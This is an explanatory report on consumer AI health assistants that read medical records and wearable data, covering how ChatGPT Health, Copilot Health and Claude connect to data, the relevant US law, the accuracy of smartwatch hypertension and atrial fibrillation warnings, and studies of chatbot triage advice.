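# Regulating AI assistants that read health records and wearable data

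## What do these assistants do with health records and wearable data?

A health assistant is a chatbot or agent that can read a user's medical records, data from a wearable device such as a smartwatch, or both. It is built on a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text how to reply to what a user types. An agent can also keep working between conversations. The main examples of health assistants are the Health feature in OpenAI's ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot Health and the health connections in Anthropic's Claude. All three appeared in the first months of 2026 and connect to hospital records only in the United States.

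Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026) pointed out that the new features formalized what many users already did when they uploaded test results or asked chatbots about symptoms. The features add a standing connection to a person's health data, so someone who used to type in a single cholesterol figure can now let the software draw on years of lab results, prescriptions and sleep data. This makes the replies more specific to the person. It also brings them closer to what a doctor does, which is why the legal questions are harder than they were for health websites.

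Suppose a 52-year-old's smartwatch logs repeated irregular pulse readings over several weeks, and their medical record lists high blood pressure, treated with medication. An irregular pulse can come from harmless extra beats or a loose strap, but it can also be a sign of atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder that raises the risk of stroke. High blood pressure raises that risk further. The pulse readings are on the phone and the blood pressure diagnosis is in the clinic's computer, but a health assistant can bring them together.

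### How the data reach the model

The user has to connect the data first. In ChatGPT, the 52-year-old opens the Health tab, searches for the clinic by name and signs in to its patient portal, the website where patients look up their own results. The watch data come through the phone. Watches and fitness apps save their readings in Apple Health on an iPhone or Health Connect on an Android phone, and the user picks which categories to share with ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's current help page, *Health in ChatGPT*, data from wearables such as WHOOP, Oura and Garmin arrive this way, but some of the makers' own scores may not transfer. So the irregular readings reach the assistant only if the watch's app passes them on and the user has shared that category.

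To fetch medical records, chatbot companies have relied on intermediaries that already have links to the thousands of American hospitals and clinics. OpenAI's partner at launch was b.well Connected Health, though OpenAI's help page no longer names an intermediary. The b.well network covers more than 2.2 million providers and 320 health plans, labs and other sources, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health to connect data from health apps, medical records*. Anthropic and Microsoft use HealthEx, which reaches more than 50,000 provider organizations. The b.well total probably counts individual clinicians rather than whole organizations, so the two figures are a poor guide to which network is larger.

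Both intermediaries use FHIR, a standard format that lets one computer system request a patient's medication list or lab results from another. HealthEx also uses TEFCA, a federal framework for exchanging records between health information networks, according to HLTH's *HealthEx and Anthropic Partner to Bring Personal Health Records Directly to Claude* (2026). Copilot users can sign in to individual portals or verify their identity digitally and have HealthEx retrieve the records.

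OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Health?*, a help page from the first half of 2026, lists lab results, visit summaries and clinical history among the data ChatGPT can receive, and adds that the data can include anything else in the record. After syncing, ChatGPT prompts the user to check a list of current conditions and medications and to add family history. This check is useful because a drug may stay on the record long after the patient has stopped taking it. If the 52-year-old gave up the blood pressure tablets last year and the record still lists them, the assistant will start with wrong information. Corrections change only the profile inside ChatGPT, since the software cannot write anything back to the clinic or to Apple Health.

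When the user asks a question, the software selects which data to give the model, and this may not include the whole record. HealthEx supplies Claude with data through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for a language model to request information from other software, and Claude retrieves only the portion it needs. ChatGPT uses connected data when they are relevant and the user's settings allow it. It does not always do so when the user expects, and OpenAI suggests adding "@Health" to a message to make it more likely. The selection matters because a reply about the pulse readings could be accurate in every sentence and still leave out the blood pressure diagnosis that makes them more serious.

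Last, the model writes its reply from the question and the entries it has received. No clinician checks the reply before the user reads it, as the law firm Epstein Becker Green notes of both ChatGPT and Claude. The companies consult doctors earlier. Over two years, more than 260 physicians gave OpenAI feedback on model outputs over 600,000 times, and Microsoft has an outside panel of more than 250 physicians.

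### The products and their users

OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health on January 7, 2026. At first it was a separate space inside ChatGPT, open to a small group from a waitlist, and it excluded users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) reports that over 230 million people worldwide asked ChatGPT about health and wellness each week, based on the company's own analysis of conversations with identifying details removed.

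On July 23, OpenAI began releasing the feature widely to American adults on the web and on iPhones, on both free and paid plans. By then, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), the weekly figure had passed 300 million. Testers had held more than 70% of their health conversations outside the separate space, and the July version can use connected data in any chat. The feature reached Android in November. *ChatGPT Health Comes to Android* (Faisal, 2026) traces that expansion to OpenAI's release notes of November 19, and *ChatGPT Health has finally arrived on Android* (Schwartz, 2026) reported it on November 24.

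The models behind the feature have also changed. In July, the free plan used GPT-5.5 Instant and paying users had GPT-5.6 Sol. On October 7, OpenAI began moving ordinary chats to its GPT-6 models (*ChatGPT release notes*, 2026). Someone who connected a record and asked a question in July, then asked it again in November, may well have had answers from two different models.

Anthropic's version is a set of connections within its ordinary chatbot. At launch, which Fortune (2026) reported on January 11, US subscribers on the paid Pro and Max plans could link their health records through HealthEx and their lab tests through Function Health, a company that arranges testing. Connections to Apple Health and Health Connect followed in beta within two weeks.

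Microsoft came third. It opened a waitlist for Copilot Health on March 12 and promised data from over 50 wearable devices (Gross, Hames and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing Copilot Health*). It later released a preview to American adults with a personal Microsoft 365 subscription (Microsoft, *Copilot Health*). The preview starts with Apple Health and will add other wearable connections later, so it currently offers less than Microsoft described in March. Amazon has also widened access to its own assistant, Health AI.

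Microsoft counts more than 50 million health questions a day across its consumer products, including the Bing search engine. That number and OpenAI's, which are often cited for the size of this market, include people who ask about health without connecting a record, and most of the questions may not be personal. Microsoft analyzed more than 500,000 Copilot health conversations from January 2026 and found that in nearly one in five, people described their own symptoms or wanted help with their own test results or conditions, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Microsoft unveils Copilot Health as an AI health companion for consumers*. The launch announcements give much less information about how many people connect their records. The closest figure is Microsoft's remark that "thousands of people" helped test Copilot Health before the preview.

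### Answers, summaries and risk notifications

The simplest output is an answer to a question. One of OpenAI's examples is "How's my cholesterol trending?", and the 52-year-old might ask what an irregular pulse means for someone with high blood pressure. A summary of records leaves the choice of what matters to the model. If asked to prepare a page for a doctor's appointment, the model might lead with the pulse readings or drop them in favor of last year's knee injury. A risk notification goes further because the user hasn't asked for it. It tells them that their data suggest a possible disease or raised risk.

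All three companies offer answers and summaries. According to MacRumors' *Claude AI iPhone App Can Now Connect to Apple Health* (2026), Claude can summarize a medical history, explain test results, detect patterns across fitness data and help prepare questions for a doctor. Anthropic says the connections help people understand their health information and prepare for talks with clinicians. These are all forms of help that a user requests, and Anthropic does not promise unprompted messages in its launch material.

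Copilot Health is harder to classify because the "proactive insights" Microsoft advertises could mean many things. Fierce Healthcare described a demonstration in which a fictional patient with diabetes and a history of high blood pressure asked about her sleep. Copilot replied that she was getting too little deep sleep and that this could raise her cardiovascular risk. When she asked for her main health challenges, it listed a recent heart attack, poorly controlled diabetes, high blood pressure, high cholesterol and the sleep problems. Neither reply was a risk notification, since she had asked a question each time, but her question about sleep did not mention her heart. A rule limited to unprompted messages would not cover statements about risk that appear in answers to milder questions.

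ChatGPT comes closest to the third kind of output. OpenAI says on its help page that ChatGPT may provide unrequested "proactive updates", for example when new medical records sync or when it detects "a new health trend" in data from Apple Health or Health Connect. OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026) lists the same updates among the uses of a person's data. OpenAI does not describe them as disease warnings, but its help page does not define what counts as a trend. A note that the 52-year-old's resting heart rate has risen since September would fit the description, and a note that the pulse readings suggest atrial fibrillation would also fit on a loose reading. Only the second is a risk notification, and OpenAI's published descriptions contain no evidence that ChatGPT sends such notifications.

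The question has become more pressing with a second OpenAI product, dots, introduced on September 29. Dots are agents inside ChatGPT that keep working on a user's goals between conversations. *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* (Southern, 2026) reports that a dot can look through connected apps and run scheduled checks without being asked. Since late October, some paying users in the United States have also been able to receive text messages from their dot, including unprompted ones. OpenAI is now bringing Health to dots. Faisal writes that a dot can use the connected data for reminders and suggestions, which again fall short of warnings. The everyday examples in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, from December 2, include a rising internet bill and a search for apartments. Still, dots now have nearly all the parts that a risk notification would need: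 a store of health data, a scheduled check and a way to reach the user's phone.

The 52-year-old can currently get an answer about the pulse readings by asking any of the three assistants, provided it has received the data. If they never ask, ChatGPT may tell them about a trend, or they may hear nothing.

### The law that applies

Under product safety law, a product, including software such as these assistants, is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating, preventing or monitoring disease. Regulators judge that intended use from the maker's claims and the product's labels and functions. A thermometer for detecting fever is a medical device, while one for roasting meat is not, even if their parts are much the same. This is why OpenAI writes that Health "is not intended for diagnosis or treatment", and why Microsoft writes much the same of Copilot Health. Such statements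 count as evidence of intended use, but so does the way the software responds when someone shows it an irregular pulse.

Data protection law governs who may hold the 52-year-old's record and watch readings, and what they may do with them. In the United States, much depends on whether the holder is a covered entity, meaning a health care provider, health plan or clearinghouse (a firm that converts billing data between the other two) that has to follow HIPAA, the health privacy law. The clinic is a covered entity, but OpenAI, as the maker of a consumer chatbot, is not. OpenAI sells hospitals a separate product, ChatGPT for Healthcare, for work that HIPAA covers. HIPAA can therefore cover a line about high blood pressure in the clinic's computer but not the same line in ChatGPT.

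Liability law determines who pays if the assistant tells the 52-year-old that the readings are nothing to worry about and a stroke follows. Epstein Becker Green interprets the companies' terms as already disclaiming liability for the accuracy of what their chatbots write about health.

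## How often is a disease warning from a wearable right?

Smartwatches were sending risk notifications long before chatbots could read their data. Apple and Fitbit watches can warn of an irregular pulse, and newer Apple Watches can also warn of possible high blood pressure (hypertension), a feature the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared in September 2025. These warnings come from fixed algorithms that the makers tested on large groups of people, so outsiders can work out how often they are right. If health assistants start sending disease warnings based on the same data, the same calculation will apply to them.

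### What the accuracy figures mean

The sensitivity of a test is the share of people with a disease whom it flags. Its specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag. Prevalence is the share of the whole group who have the disease, whether or not they know it. Someone who has just received a warning wants to know how likely it is to be right. That is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of people who receive a warning who really have the condition, and it depends on the other three figures:

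PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The part before the division sign is the share of the group who receive a true warning. The part after it is the share who receive any warning, true or false. Both depend on prevalence, so most of the same watch's warnings can be right in one group and wrong in another.

### Apple's hypertension notification

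The Apple Watch checks for signs of hypertension without measuring blood pressure. It shines light into the skin and records how the volume of blood changes with each heartbeat, a method called photoplethysmography (PPG). The software takes a 60-second sample about every two hours while the wearer sits still, and scores each sample for signs of hypertension. After 30 days it averages the scores and sends a notification if the average is above a threshold. The feature is for people aged 22 or over who have no diagnosis of hypertension and are not pregnant. The 52-year-old from the earlier example already has the diagnosis, so this warning is not meant for them.

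To validate the feature, Apple (2025) enrolled 2,229 people without a diagnosis. They wore the watch for at least 12 hours a day and took their blood pressure at home with an ordinary cuff twice a day for 30 days. Apple defined hypertension as an average of at least 130 for the upper number or 80 for the lower one. Of the 1,863 people with enough data, 585 had hypertension, and the watch notified 241 of them, a sensitivity of 41.2%. It correctly sent no notification to 1,179 of the other 1,278, a specificity of 92.3%. Apple set the threshold to keep false warnings rare, so the watch missed more than half of the cases.

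In Apple's own study, 71% of the hypertension notifications were right (241 out of 340). But Apple had recruited some participants because they were at risk, and 31% of all participants in the analysis had hypertension. In a group where hypertension is less common, a smaller share of the notifications would be right.

In a research letter published in JAMA in February 2026, Jordana Cohen, Adam Bress and colleagues combined Apple's accuracy figures with a national health survey to estimate what a notification would mean for different groups of American adults. According to the University of Utah's *New Study Reveals Gaps in Smartwatch's Ability* (2026), 14% of eligible adults under 30 and 45% of those aged 60 and over have hypertension without knowing it.

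Among 1,000 people under 30, about 140 have hypertension, and the watch warns 41.2% of them, or 58 people. It also warns 7.7% of the 860 who do not have it, or 66 people. Of the 124 people warned, 58 have hypertension, so the PPV is about 47%, and a warning is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. The same calculation for people aged 60 and over gives a PPV of about 81%.

| Out of 1,000 people | Under 30 | 60 and over |
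|---|---|---|
| Have hypertension | 140 | 450 |
| True warnings | 58 | 185 |
| False warnings | 66 | 42 |
| Share of warnings that are right | 47% | 81% |
| Hypertension but no warning | 82 | 265 |
| No hypertension and no warning | 794 | 508 |
| Share of those without a warning who have hypertension | 9% | 34% |

The last row gives the chance that someone who gets no warning has hypertension anyway. It is about 9% for a person under 30 (the JAMA letter gives 10%, probably because the 14% is rounded) and about one in three for someone of 60 or over. Warnings are more trustworthy in the older group, but the absence of a warning is much less reassuring.

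Doctors often express a warning's accuracy with likelihood ratios, which show how much a test result changes the odds of disease. According to *Smartwatch Screening for Hypertension*, a blog post from the American Academy of Family Physicians, a notification multiplies the odds of hypertension by 5.35 and the absence of one multiplies them by 0.64, so a notification is much stronger evidence for hypertension than its absence is against it.

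Across all the eligible adults in the survey, 3,983 people who represent 127 million Americans, 69.1% of those who received a notification would have hypertension, according to ConsultantLive's *Apple Watch Hypertension Notifications May Give False Reassurance*. So would about 21% of those who received no notification. The University of Utah reports that among Black adults, a notification raises the chance of hypertension from 36% to 75%, and the absence of one lowers it to 26%. Among Hispanic adults, a notification raises the chance from 24% to 63%, and the absence of one lowers it to 17%. The results differ between groups because the prevalence of hypertension differs, since the calculation assumes that the watch works equally well for everyone.

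That assumption doesn't quite hold for age, because Apple found lower sensitivity and higher specificity in people under 60 than in older people. So the 47% for young adults is probably a little too low and the 81% for older adults a little too high, but the gap between them would still be large.

In Apple's study, 53 of the 99 false warnings went to people with elevated blood pressure, just below the cutoff for hypertension. These people had some reason to watch their blood pressure. Specificity was 95.3% among people with normal pressure and 82.8% among those with elevated pressure. The watch detected a larger share of the more serious cases, with a sensitivity of 29.6% for the milder stage 1 hypertension and 53.7% for stage 2, but it still missed nearly half of the people with stage 2.

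In Sensible Medicine's *How Good is the Apple Watch at Detecting Hypertension?*, a physician assumed a prevalence of 20%, calculated a PPV of 56%, and argued that the exact figure matters less than whether a notification helps someone get to a doctor. This is a reasonable view of hypertension because it is easy to check; the notification advises users to take cuff readings at home for seven days. The argument is less convincing for diseases that take a scan or a week of monitoring to rule out.

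### How a newer algorithm compares with a clinic cuff

A watch can miss more than half of all cases of high blood pressure, but a single reading at a doctor's office also misses many. Researchers at Google compared the two in a study published in Nature in November 2026. In Google Research's *Detecting signs of hypertension using wearable sensors*, Di Achille and Poh present the system as a way to find signs of high blood pressure passively with standard smartwatch sensors. Like Apple's feature, the software looks for a lasting pattern over several days rather than estimating blood pressure at any one moment.

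Google's researchers trained the system on almost 500,000 hours of watch data from 2,109 people and tested it on 196 others, according to 赵's *智能手表也能检测高血压了* (2026), a Chinese news report. They checked the watch and a clinic cuff against 24-hour monitoring, in which a cuff takes readings throughout the day and night. The watch found 65.8% of the people with hypertension and the clinic cuff found 55.3%, but the group was so small that the difference could easily be due to chance. Both correctly ruled out hypertension in about 90% of the people who did not have it. The researchers do not regard the watch as a replacement for the cuff.

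IT之家's *谷歌AI新研究* (2026) gives a PPV of 80.6% for the watch and 77.8% for the clinic cuff. Those figures apply to a group in which 76 of the 196 people (39%) had hypertension. At the 14% prevalence among Americans under 30, the formula gives the watch a PPV of about 52%, not far above the figure for Apple's feature. The watch improves on Apple's feature mainly by catching more cases. With Google's figures, a person of 60 or over who received no warning would have about a 24% chance of hypertension, compared with 34% with Apple's. The comparison is rough because Apple used home cuff readings as its reference and Google used 24-hour monitoring. Google also excluded people with a history of heart disease and people on blood pressure drugs, so its results are weak evidence about a user like the 52-year-old.

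### Warnings about an irregular pulse

The warning the 52-year-old might receive is the older kind, for an irregular pulse that could be atrial fibrillation. Two very large American studies tested it. They are now dated, and Johnson, Diederichsen and colleagues (2025) point out in *What's the best way to leverage 31 million days of ECG data?* that Apple has not published the details of its later algorithms. The studies are still useful because each produced two very different estimates of how often a notification is right.

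*Large-Scale Assessment of a Smartwatch to Identify Atrial Fibrillation* (Perez, Mahaffey and colleagues, 2019) describes the Apple Heart Study, which recruited 419,297 Apple Watch users who said they did not have atrial fibrillation. Over a median of 117 days, 2,161 of them (0.52%) received a notification. The researchers offered these people a video visit with a doctor and then an ECG patch, a stick-on device that records the heart's electrical activity for up to a week. 945 attended the first visit and 450 returned a patch with usable data, according to Healio's *Apple Heart Study publication offers further insights on AF detection from wearables* (2019). The patch detected atrial fibrillation in 34% of those 450 people.

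Some participants in the same study received another notification while they were wearing the patch, so the researchers could check their heart rhythm at that moment. In 72 of 86 cases (84%), the participant was in atrial fibrillation.

The Fitbit Heart Study had much the same design and enrolled 455,699 Fitbit users between May and October 2020 (Lubitz, Faranesh and colleagues, 2022, *Detection of Atrial Fibrillation in a Large Population Using Wearable Devices*). Its algorithm was stricter than Apple's and sent a notification only after at least 30 minutes of continuous irregular rhythm while the wearer was still. It notified 4,728 people (1.0%), of whom 1,057 returned a usable patch. The patch showed atrial fibrillation in 340 of them (32.2%). Among 225 people who had another detection while wearing the patch and whose recordings the cardiologists could read, 221 were in atrial fibrillation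 at the time, a PPV of 98.2%.

| | Apple Heart Study | Fitbit Heart Study |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolled | 419,297 | 455,699 |
| Notified | 2,161 (0.52%) | 4,728 (1.0%) |
| Returned a usable patch | 450 | 1,057 |
| Atrial fibrillation at any time on the patch | 34% | 32.2% |
| Atrial fibrillation at the moment of a new notification | 84% | 98.2% |

The low and high figures differ because they measure different things. The low ones show how many people had atrial fibrillation at some point in a single week, which began about 13 days after the notification in Apple's study and a median of nearly 19 days after it in Fitbit's. Early atrial fibrillation often comes and goes, so an episode that set off a correct notification could be over by the time the patch arrived. Perez and colleagues warn that a clear patch does not prove the first notification wrong. The true share of correct first notifications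 is therefore probably higher than a third.

The high figures probably overstate the PPV for ordinary users. Everyone who contributed to them had already received one notification, and about a third of the people wearing patches had atrial fibrillation, many times the share among ordinary users. Lubitz and colleagues acknowledge that this high prevalence may have raised the PPV. During the patch week, the Fitbit algorithm had a sensitivity of 67.6% and a specificity of 98.4%. Putting these into the formula gives a PPV of about 95% at a prevalence of 32% and about 30% at a prevalence of 1%.

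That last number is too pessimistic, because only 1% of participants received any notification in about four months, so the false-warning rate among ordinary users must have been lower than 1.6% a week. But it shows why a maker cannot simply quote the 98.2% to someone who has just had a first notification. The chance that this person's warning is right lies somewhere between the low and high figures, and the two studies do not narrow it down much further. The 52-year-old's repeated irregular readings and high blood pressure make atrial fibrillation more likely than in an average user, but it is unclear by how much.

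The lack of a warning is also weak evidence that someone does not have atrial fibrillation. Fitbit did not detect the condition that week in about a third of the people whose patch showed it. Fitbit's algorithm worked mostly while people slept, and 75 of the 340 people with atrial fibrillation had it only while awake. In the survey at the end of the study, about 450 people who had received a notification reported a new diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, and so did 2,363 people who had not. Self-reported diagnoses are unreliable, but 2,363 is too many to ignore. Apple's algorithm took a one-minute sample only every two hours unless it found something irregular, so it could also miss short episodes. Johnson and colleagues conclude that nobody should use a smartwatch to rule out atrial fibrillation.

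Many published accuracy figures look much better than this. *Accuracy of Smartwatches in the Detection of Atrial Fibrillation* (2025), which pools earlier studies, reports a sensitivity of 94.8%. Part of the gap probably comes from test conditions, since a clean recording from someone sitting still is easier to classify than weeks of data from daily life.

Reported accuracy also depends on how a study counts recordings that the device cannot classify. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Wearable ECG Devices for Atrial Fibrillation and ST-Segment Changes* (2025) describes a study of the Apple Watch's ECG function, which users start themselves by touching the watch. In patients awaiting treatment to reset their heart rhythm, sensitivity was 94.6% and specificity 100% when they could repeat an unclassifiable recording. When the researchers counted unclassifiable recordings as errors, the figures fell to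 66.2% and 73.4%. More than a quarter of first recordings were unclassifiable, so a user at home would often get one.

### What happens when one assistant watches for many conditions

So far each warning has concerned one disease. A health assistant with access to heart rate, sleep, lab results and prescriptions could check for dozens, and each extra check adds another chance of a false warning.

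Suppose a user is checked for 10 diseases they do not have, and each check has a specificity of 95%. If the checks are independent, the chance that none of them gives a false warning is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the chance of at least one false warning is about 40%. With 20 checks, it rises to about 64%. Reducing it to 5% would require each of the 20 checks to have a specificity of about 99.7%, far above that of either hypertension algorithm.

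Many of the extra diseases would also be rare, which lowers the PPV. If one person in 1,000 has a disease and a check for it has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, fewer than 2% of its warnings will be right. An assistant could therefore be fairly accurate about each disease and still send mostly false warnings.

In practice, errors in different checks are not fully independent. A loose strap can disturb several measurements at once, and one unusual feature of a person's blood vessels could trigger false warnings for several conditions. Fewer users would then get a false warning, but those who did would tend to get several. The average for 20 checks at 95% specificity would still be one false warning per healthy user.

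Repeating the same check over time has a similar effect. Apple's software evaluates each 30-day period separately, but the 92.3% specificity comes from a study in which people took readings for only 30 days. If each month were independent, about 62% of users without hypertension would receive at least one false notification within a year. The months are surely not independent, because a person's pulse pattern probably changes little from one month to the next. If every month gave the same result, the share would stay at about 8%. The real figure should be between these two, but Apple's validation paper does not report it.

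*Rates and predictors of hospital visits after "Possible AF" alerts* (Kakei, Senoo and colleagues, 2026) followed 3,820 people in Japan aged 60 or over who were taking medication for hypertension. They were asked to take two readings every morning and two every evening for three months, using a home blood pressure monitor that also records a 30-second ECG. Almost half of them, 1,700 people, received at least one "possible AF" alert. Cardiologists reviewed the recordings and confirmed atrial fibrillation in only 220 people, or 12.9% of those alerted.

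About 41% of the participants without confirmed atrial fibrillation had at least one alert. Someone who followed the instructions would have made around 360 recordings. Over that many recordings, a monitor that gave a false alert only once in every 700 would still alert about two in five people without the disease at least once, if errors were independent.

False warnings also use up medical care. Johnson and colleagues estimate that checking for atrial fibrillation alone would take 31 million days of ECG recordings if every smartwatch user in the world who receives an irregular pulse notification were monitored for a week. They would rather use much of this capacity for patients whose doctors already have a reason to look for the condition.

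A health assistant that combined separate checks well could do better than the checks do separately. A medical record can show that a user is 62 and has diabetes, which changes the prevalence that applies to them, and a normal cuff reading from last week can be a reason to withhold a warning. The figures from Apple, Google and Fitbit would not apply to such a system because it would make a different decision from the one those companies tested, so it would need new measurements of sensitivity and specificity.

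### Skin tone, age and type of device

Optical sensors depend on light passing through skin, and darker skin absorbs more of it. *Race Correction and Algorithmic Bias in Atrial Fibrillation Wearable Technologies* (2023) criticizes the Fitbit researchers for comparing accuracy across age groups but not racial groups. In the Fitbit study, 73% of participants were White.

Apple did compare results by race and skin tone for its hypertension feature. After adjusting for age, weight, blood pressure and other differences, it found no clinically meaningful difference. This is reassuring, but it applies only to the people whose data Apple could use. People with the two darkest skin types on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale made up 15.1% of those enrolled but 12.2% of those in the final analysis. By those percentages, about a third of them were missing from the final analysis, compared with about one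 in seven of the other participants.

Apple excluded people who had too little watch data, had too few cuff readings or seriously departed from the study plan, but does not break these reasons down by skin tone. If the watch often failed to get a usable signal from people with dark skin, its sensitivity for them would be lower in real life than in the study. The skin tone figures may also need correcting, because the same table's figures for sex mistakenly imply that Apple analyzed more women than it enrolled.

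Age affects how often people receive an irregular pulse warning more than how often the warning is right. In the Fitbit study, 3.6% of participants aged 65 or over received a notification, compared with 0.7% of younger participants. The PPV at the moment of a new detection was about the same for older participants (97.0%) as for all participants (98.2%). In the Apple Heart Study, the PPV was somewhat lower for participants aged 65 or over (78%) than for all participants (84%).

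Differences between devices are harder to judge. The 2025 meta-analysis gives sensitivities for atrial fibrillation from 65.6% for Fitbit to 98.7% for Amazfit, with Apple at 93.6% and Samsung at 96.6%. It is hard to rank the brands fairly from these figures because they were mostly tested in different studies and on different people, and the uncertainty range for Fitbit is 52% to 77%. The variation is still a problem for a health assistant that accepts data from many brands, as Microsoft plans for Copilot Health, because a rule for irregular pulses that works well with one brand could miss many more cases, or raise many more false alarms, with another.

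## How good is a language model's advice about a person's own health data?

A smartwatch either sends a warning or doesn't, so its accuracy can be measured mostly by counting how often it is right. Advice in words is harder to score, because a reply can get every fact right and still leave the reader unsure whether to call an ambulance. Many researchers therefore test triage, the decision about how soon someone needs care and where they should get it. Under-triage means advising less urgent care than the person's condition needs, which can kill. Over-triage means advising more urgent care than needed, which wastes time and money.

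### Can a chatbot recognize an emergency?

Two days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York began testing it. Their study, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), used 30 medical scenarios, each in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as lab results and vital signs. The researchers also varied the patient's race and sex, whether a friend or relative had commented on the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble reaching or paying for care. They tested each of the 60 versions with all 16 combinations of these factors and collected 960 responses.

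Each prompt told ChatGPT Health to choose one of four levels of urgency. Three physicians had assigned the correct levels using clinical guidelines. For half of the vignettes they accepted only one answer:

| Correct advice | Vignettes | Responses that were right |
|---|---|---|
| A: monitor at home | 8 | 35.2% |
| B: see a doctor within weeks | 8 | 93.0% |
| C: see a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 76.9% |
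| D: go to the emergency department now | 4 | 48.4% |

The last row drew the most attention. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (51.6%), ChatGPT Health told the patient to see a doctor within a day or two. But the 64 responses came from four vignettes about only two conditions, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In one asthma reply, ChatGPT Health noted an early sign that the patient was not breathing out enough carbon dioxide, then discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

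In a separate check on stroke, meningitis, severe allergic reactions and tears in the aorta, none of the system's 128 responses recommended less urgent care than was needed. The study is good evidence that the January version could miss emergencies that are dangerous because of how they are developing, but weak evidence of how often the system would miss emergencies in general.

For a health assistant, comparing each scenario with and without objective findings matters more. Adding the findings raised overall accuracy from 54.6% to 77.9%. Much of the improvement was in minor illnesses, where the over-triage rate fell from 95.3% to 34.4%. ChatGPT Health advised a patient with a sore throat to see a doctor in 13 of 16 responses, but always advised staying home when the scenario included a negative strep test and a normal blood count. A connected medical record could supply this kind of information.

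In emergencies, the extra findings did not help. The under-triage rate was 56.2% with them and 46.9% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. All five ketoacidosis errors occurred in the version with lab results, and one of those replies described the patient's potassium and creatinine levels as "reassuring".

Normal results had a clearer effect when the patient reported suicidal thoughts. A banner linking to a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses when the vignette contained only symptoms, but in none when it also included normal lab results, which are irrelevant to suicide risk.

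Comments from friends and relatives had a smaller effect. They raised the share of changed recommendations in borderline cases from 3.3% to 13.3%, and nearly all the changed answers stayed within the range the physicians accepted. Race and sex had no significant effect, but the study was too small to rule one out. The feature then used a version of GPT-5 mini, which OpenAI has since replaced.

### How much does the test format matter?

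Ramaswamy and colleagues made ChatGPT Health answer with a letter, rely only on the message and ask no clarifying questions, but few people use a chatbot that way. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the same 60 vignettes to six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They used both the original wording and a rewrite in the style of a patient's message, and let the models answer either with a letter or in their own words.

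| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Acceptable answers, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's style | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

The format barely changed overall accuracy, but it tripled the under-triage rate in emergencies. When free-text answers to patient-style messages counted as under-triage, they were always just one urgency level too low. For ketoacidosis without lab results, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones, get seen the same day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not take them. Two language models graded the answers by their main recommendation, so this advice often counted as "within 24–48 hours". A physician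 reviewed a sample of answers and rated 20 of 23 as safe.

Requiring models to answer by choosing a letter can make their advice look worse. In an earlier experiment, the researchers tested three models on their own asthma case. The models recommended the emergency department in all 75 free-text answers, but in only 10 of 75 when they had to choose a letter. The 51.6% figure from Mount Sinai is therefore a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health fails its users.

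The retest does not show that the models' advice is safe either. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health itself, which was unavailable in Australia, and did not repeat the versions that included friends' comments or barriers to care. On the asthma vignette without objective findings, their models recommended the emergency department in only 4 of 12 runs, even in the original format. The physician who reviewed the answers disagreed with the emergency label for asthma, so part of the dispute is between doctors. Conditional advice such as "go if your reading is high" also works only if the user understands it and acts on it, which a test without human users cannot show.

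A later study did not force the chatbots to answer with a letter. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) put 150 questions about breathing problems to three chatbots in July 2026. Respiratory physicians graded the replies without knowing which model wrote them. For the 50 questions that called for emergency care, ChatGPT-5.5 advised less urgent care than needed in 8% of cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%. Across all the questions, the physicians found 88.0% of ChatGPT's first answers clinically acceptable, compared with 81.3% for Gemini and 74.0% for Grok.

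Those results are more encouraging than the January ones, although the cases were different and even the best chatbot under-triaged about one emergency in twelve. Much older models did worse on another set of cases. *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy of Ada Health and WebMD* reports that ChatGPT 3.5's triage was unsafe for 41% of 37 emergency department patients and ChatGPT 4.0's for 22%. The models have probably improved, but these tests are too different to show by how much.

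### What gets lost between a person and a model?

In all of these tests, the researchers chose what information the model received, whereas a real user has to work out which symptoms to mention. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean et al., 2026) reports a randomized study at Oxford in which members of the public worked through medical scenarios with the help of language models. When given the full scenario, the models alone identified the underlying conditions far more often than the people using them did.

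Ramaswamy and colleagues, citing the Oxford study, note that people leave out symptoms and misapply even correct advice. The models in the Oxford study are now several generations old, and a newer model could recover some of the missing information by asking for it.

In *CARE-Bench*, Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026) tested whether models do this. They rebuilt 500 medical conversations so that the patient's information arrived in up to three stages, and labeled the best next step at each stage as asking for more information, suggesting self-care, recommending a routine appointment or recommending urgent care. They scored 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 269 stages held back for the final test.

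When the best step was to ask for more information, only 19.0% of answers did so as their main action. A short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented raised this to 33.5%. The most common mistake was to recommend a routine appointment too early. With that instruction, the models' average accuracy was 73.9% once all the information had arrived, compared with 58.4% across all stages. (Both figures come from the half of the test cases that the researchers have made public.)

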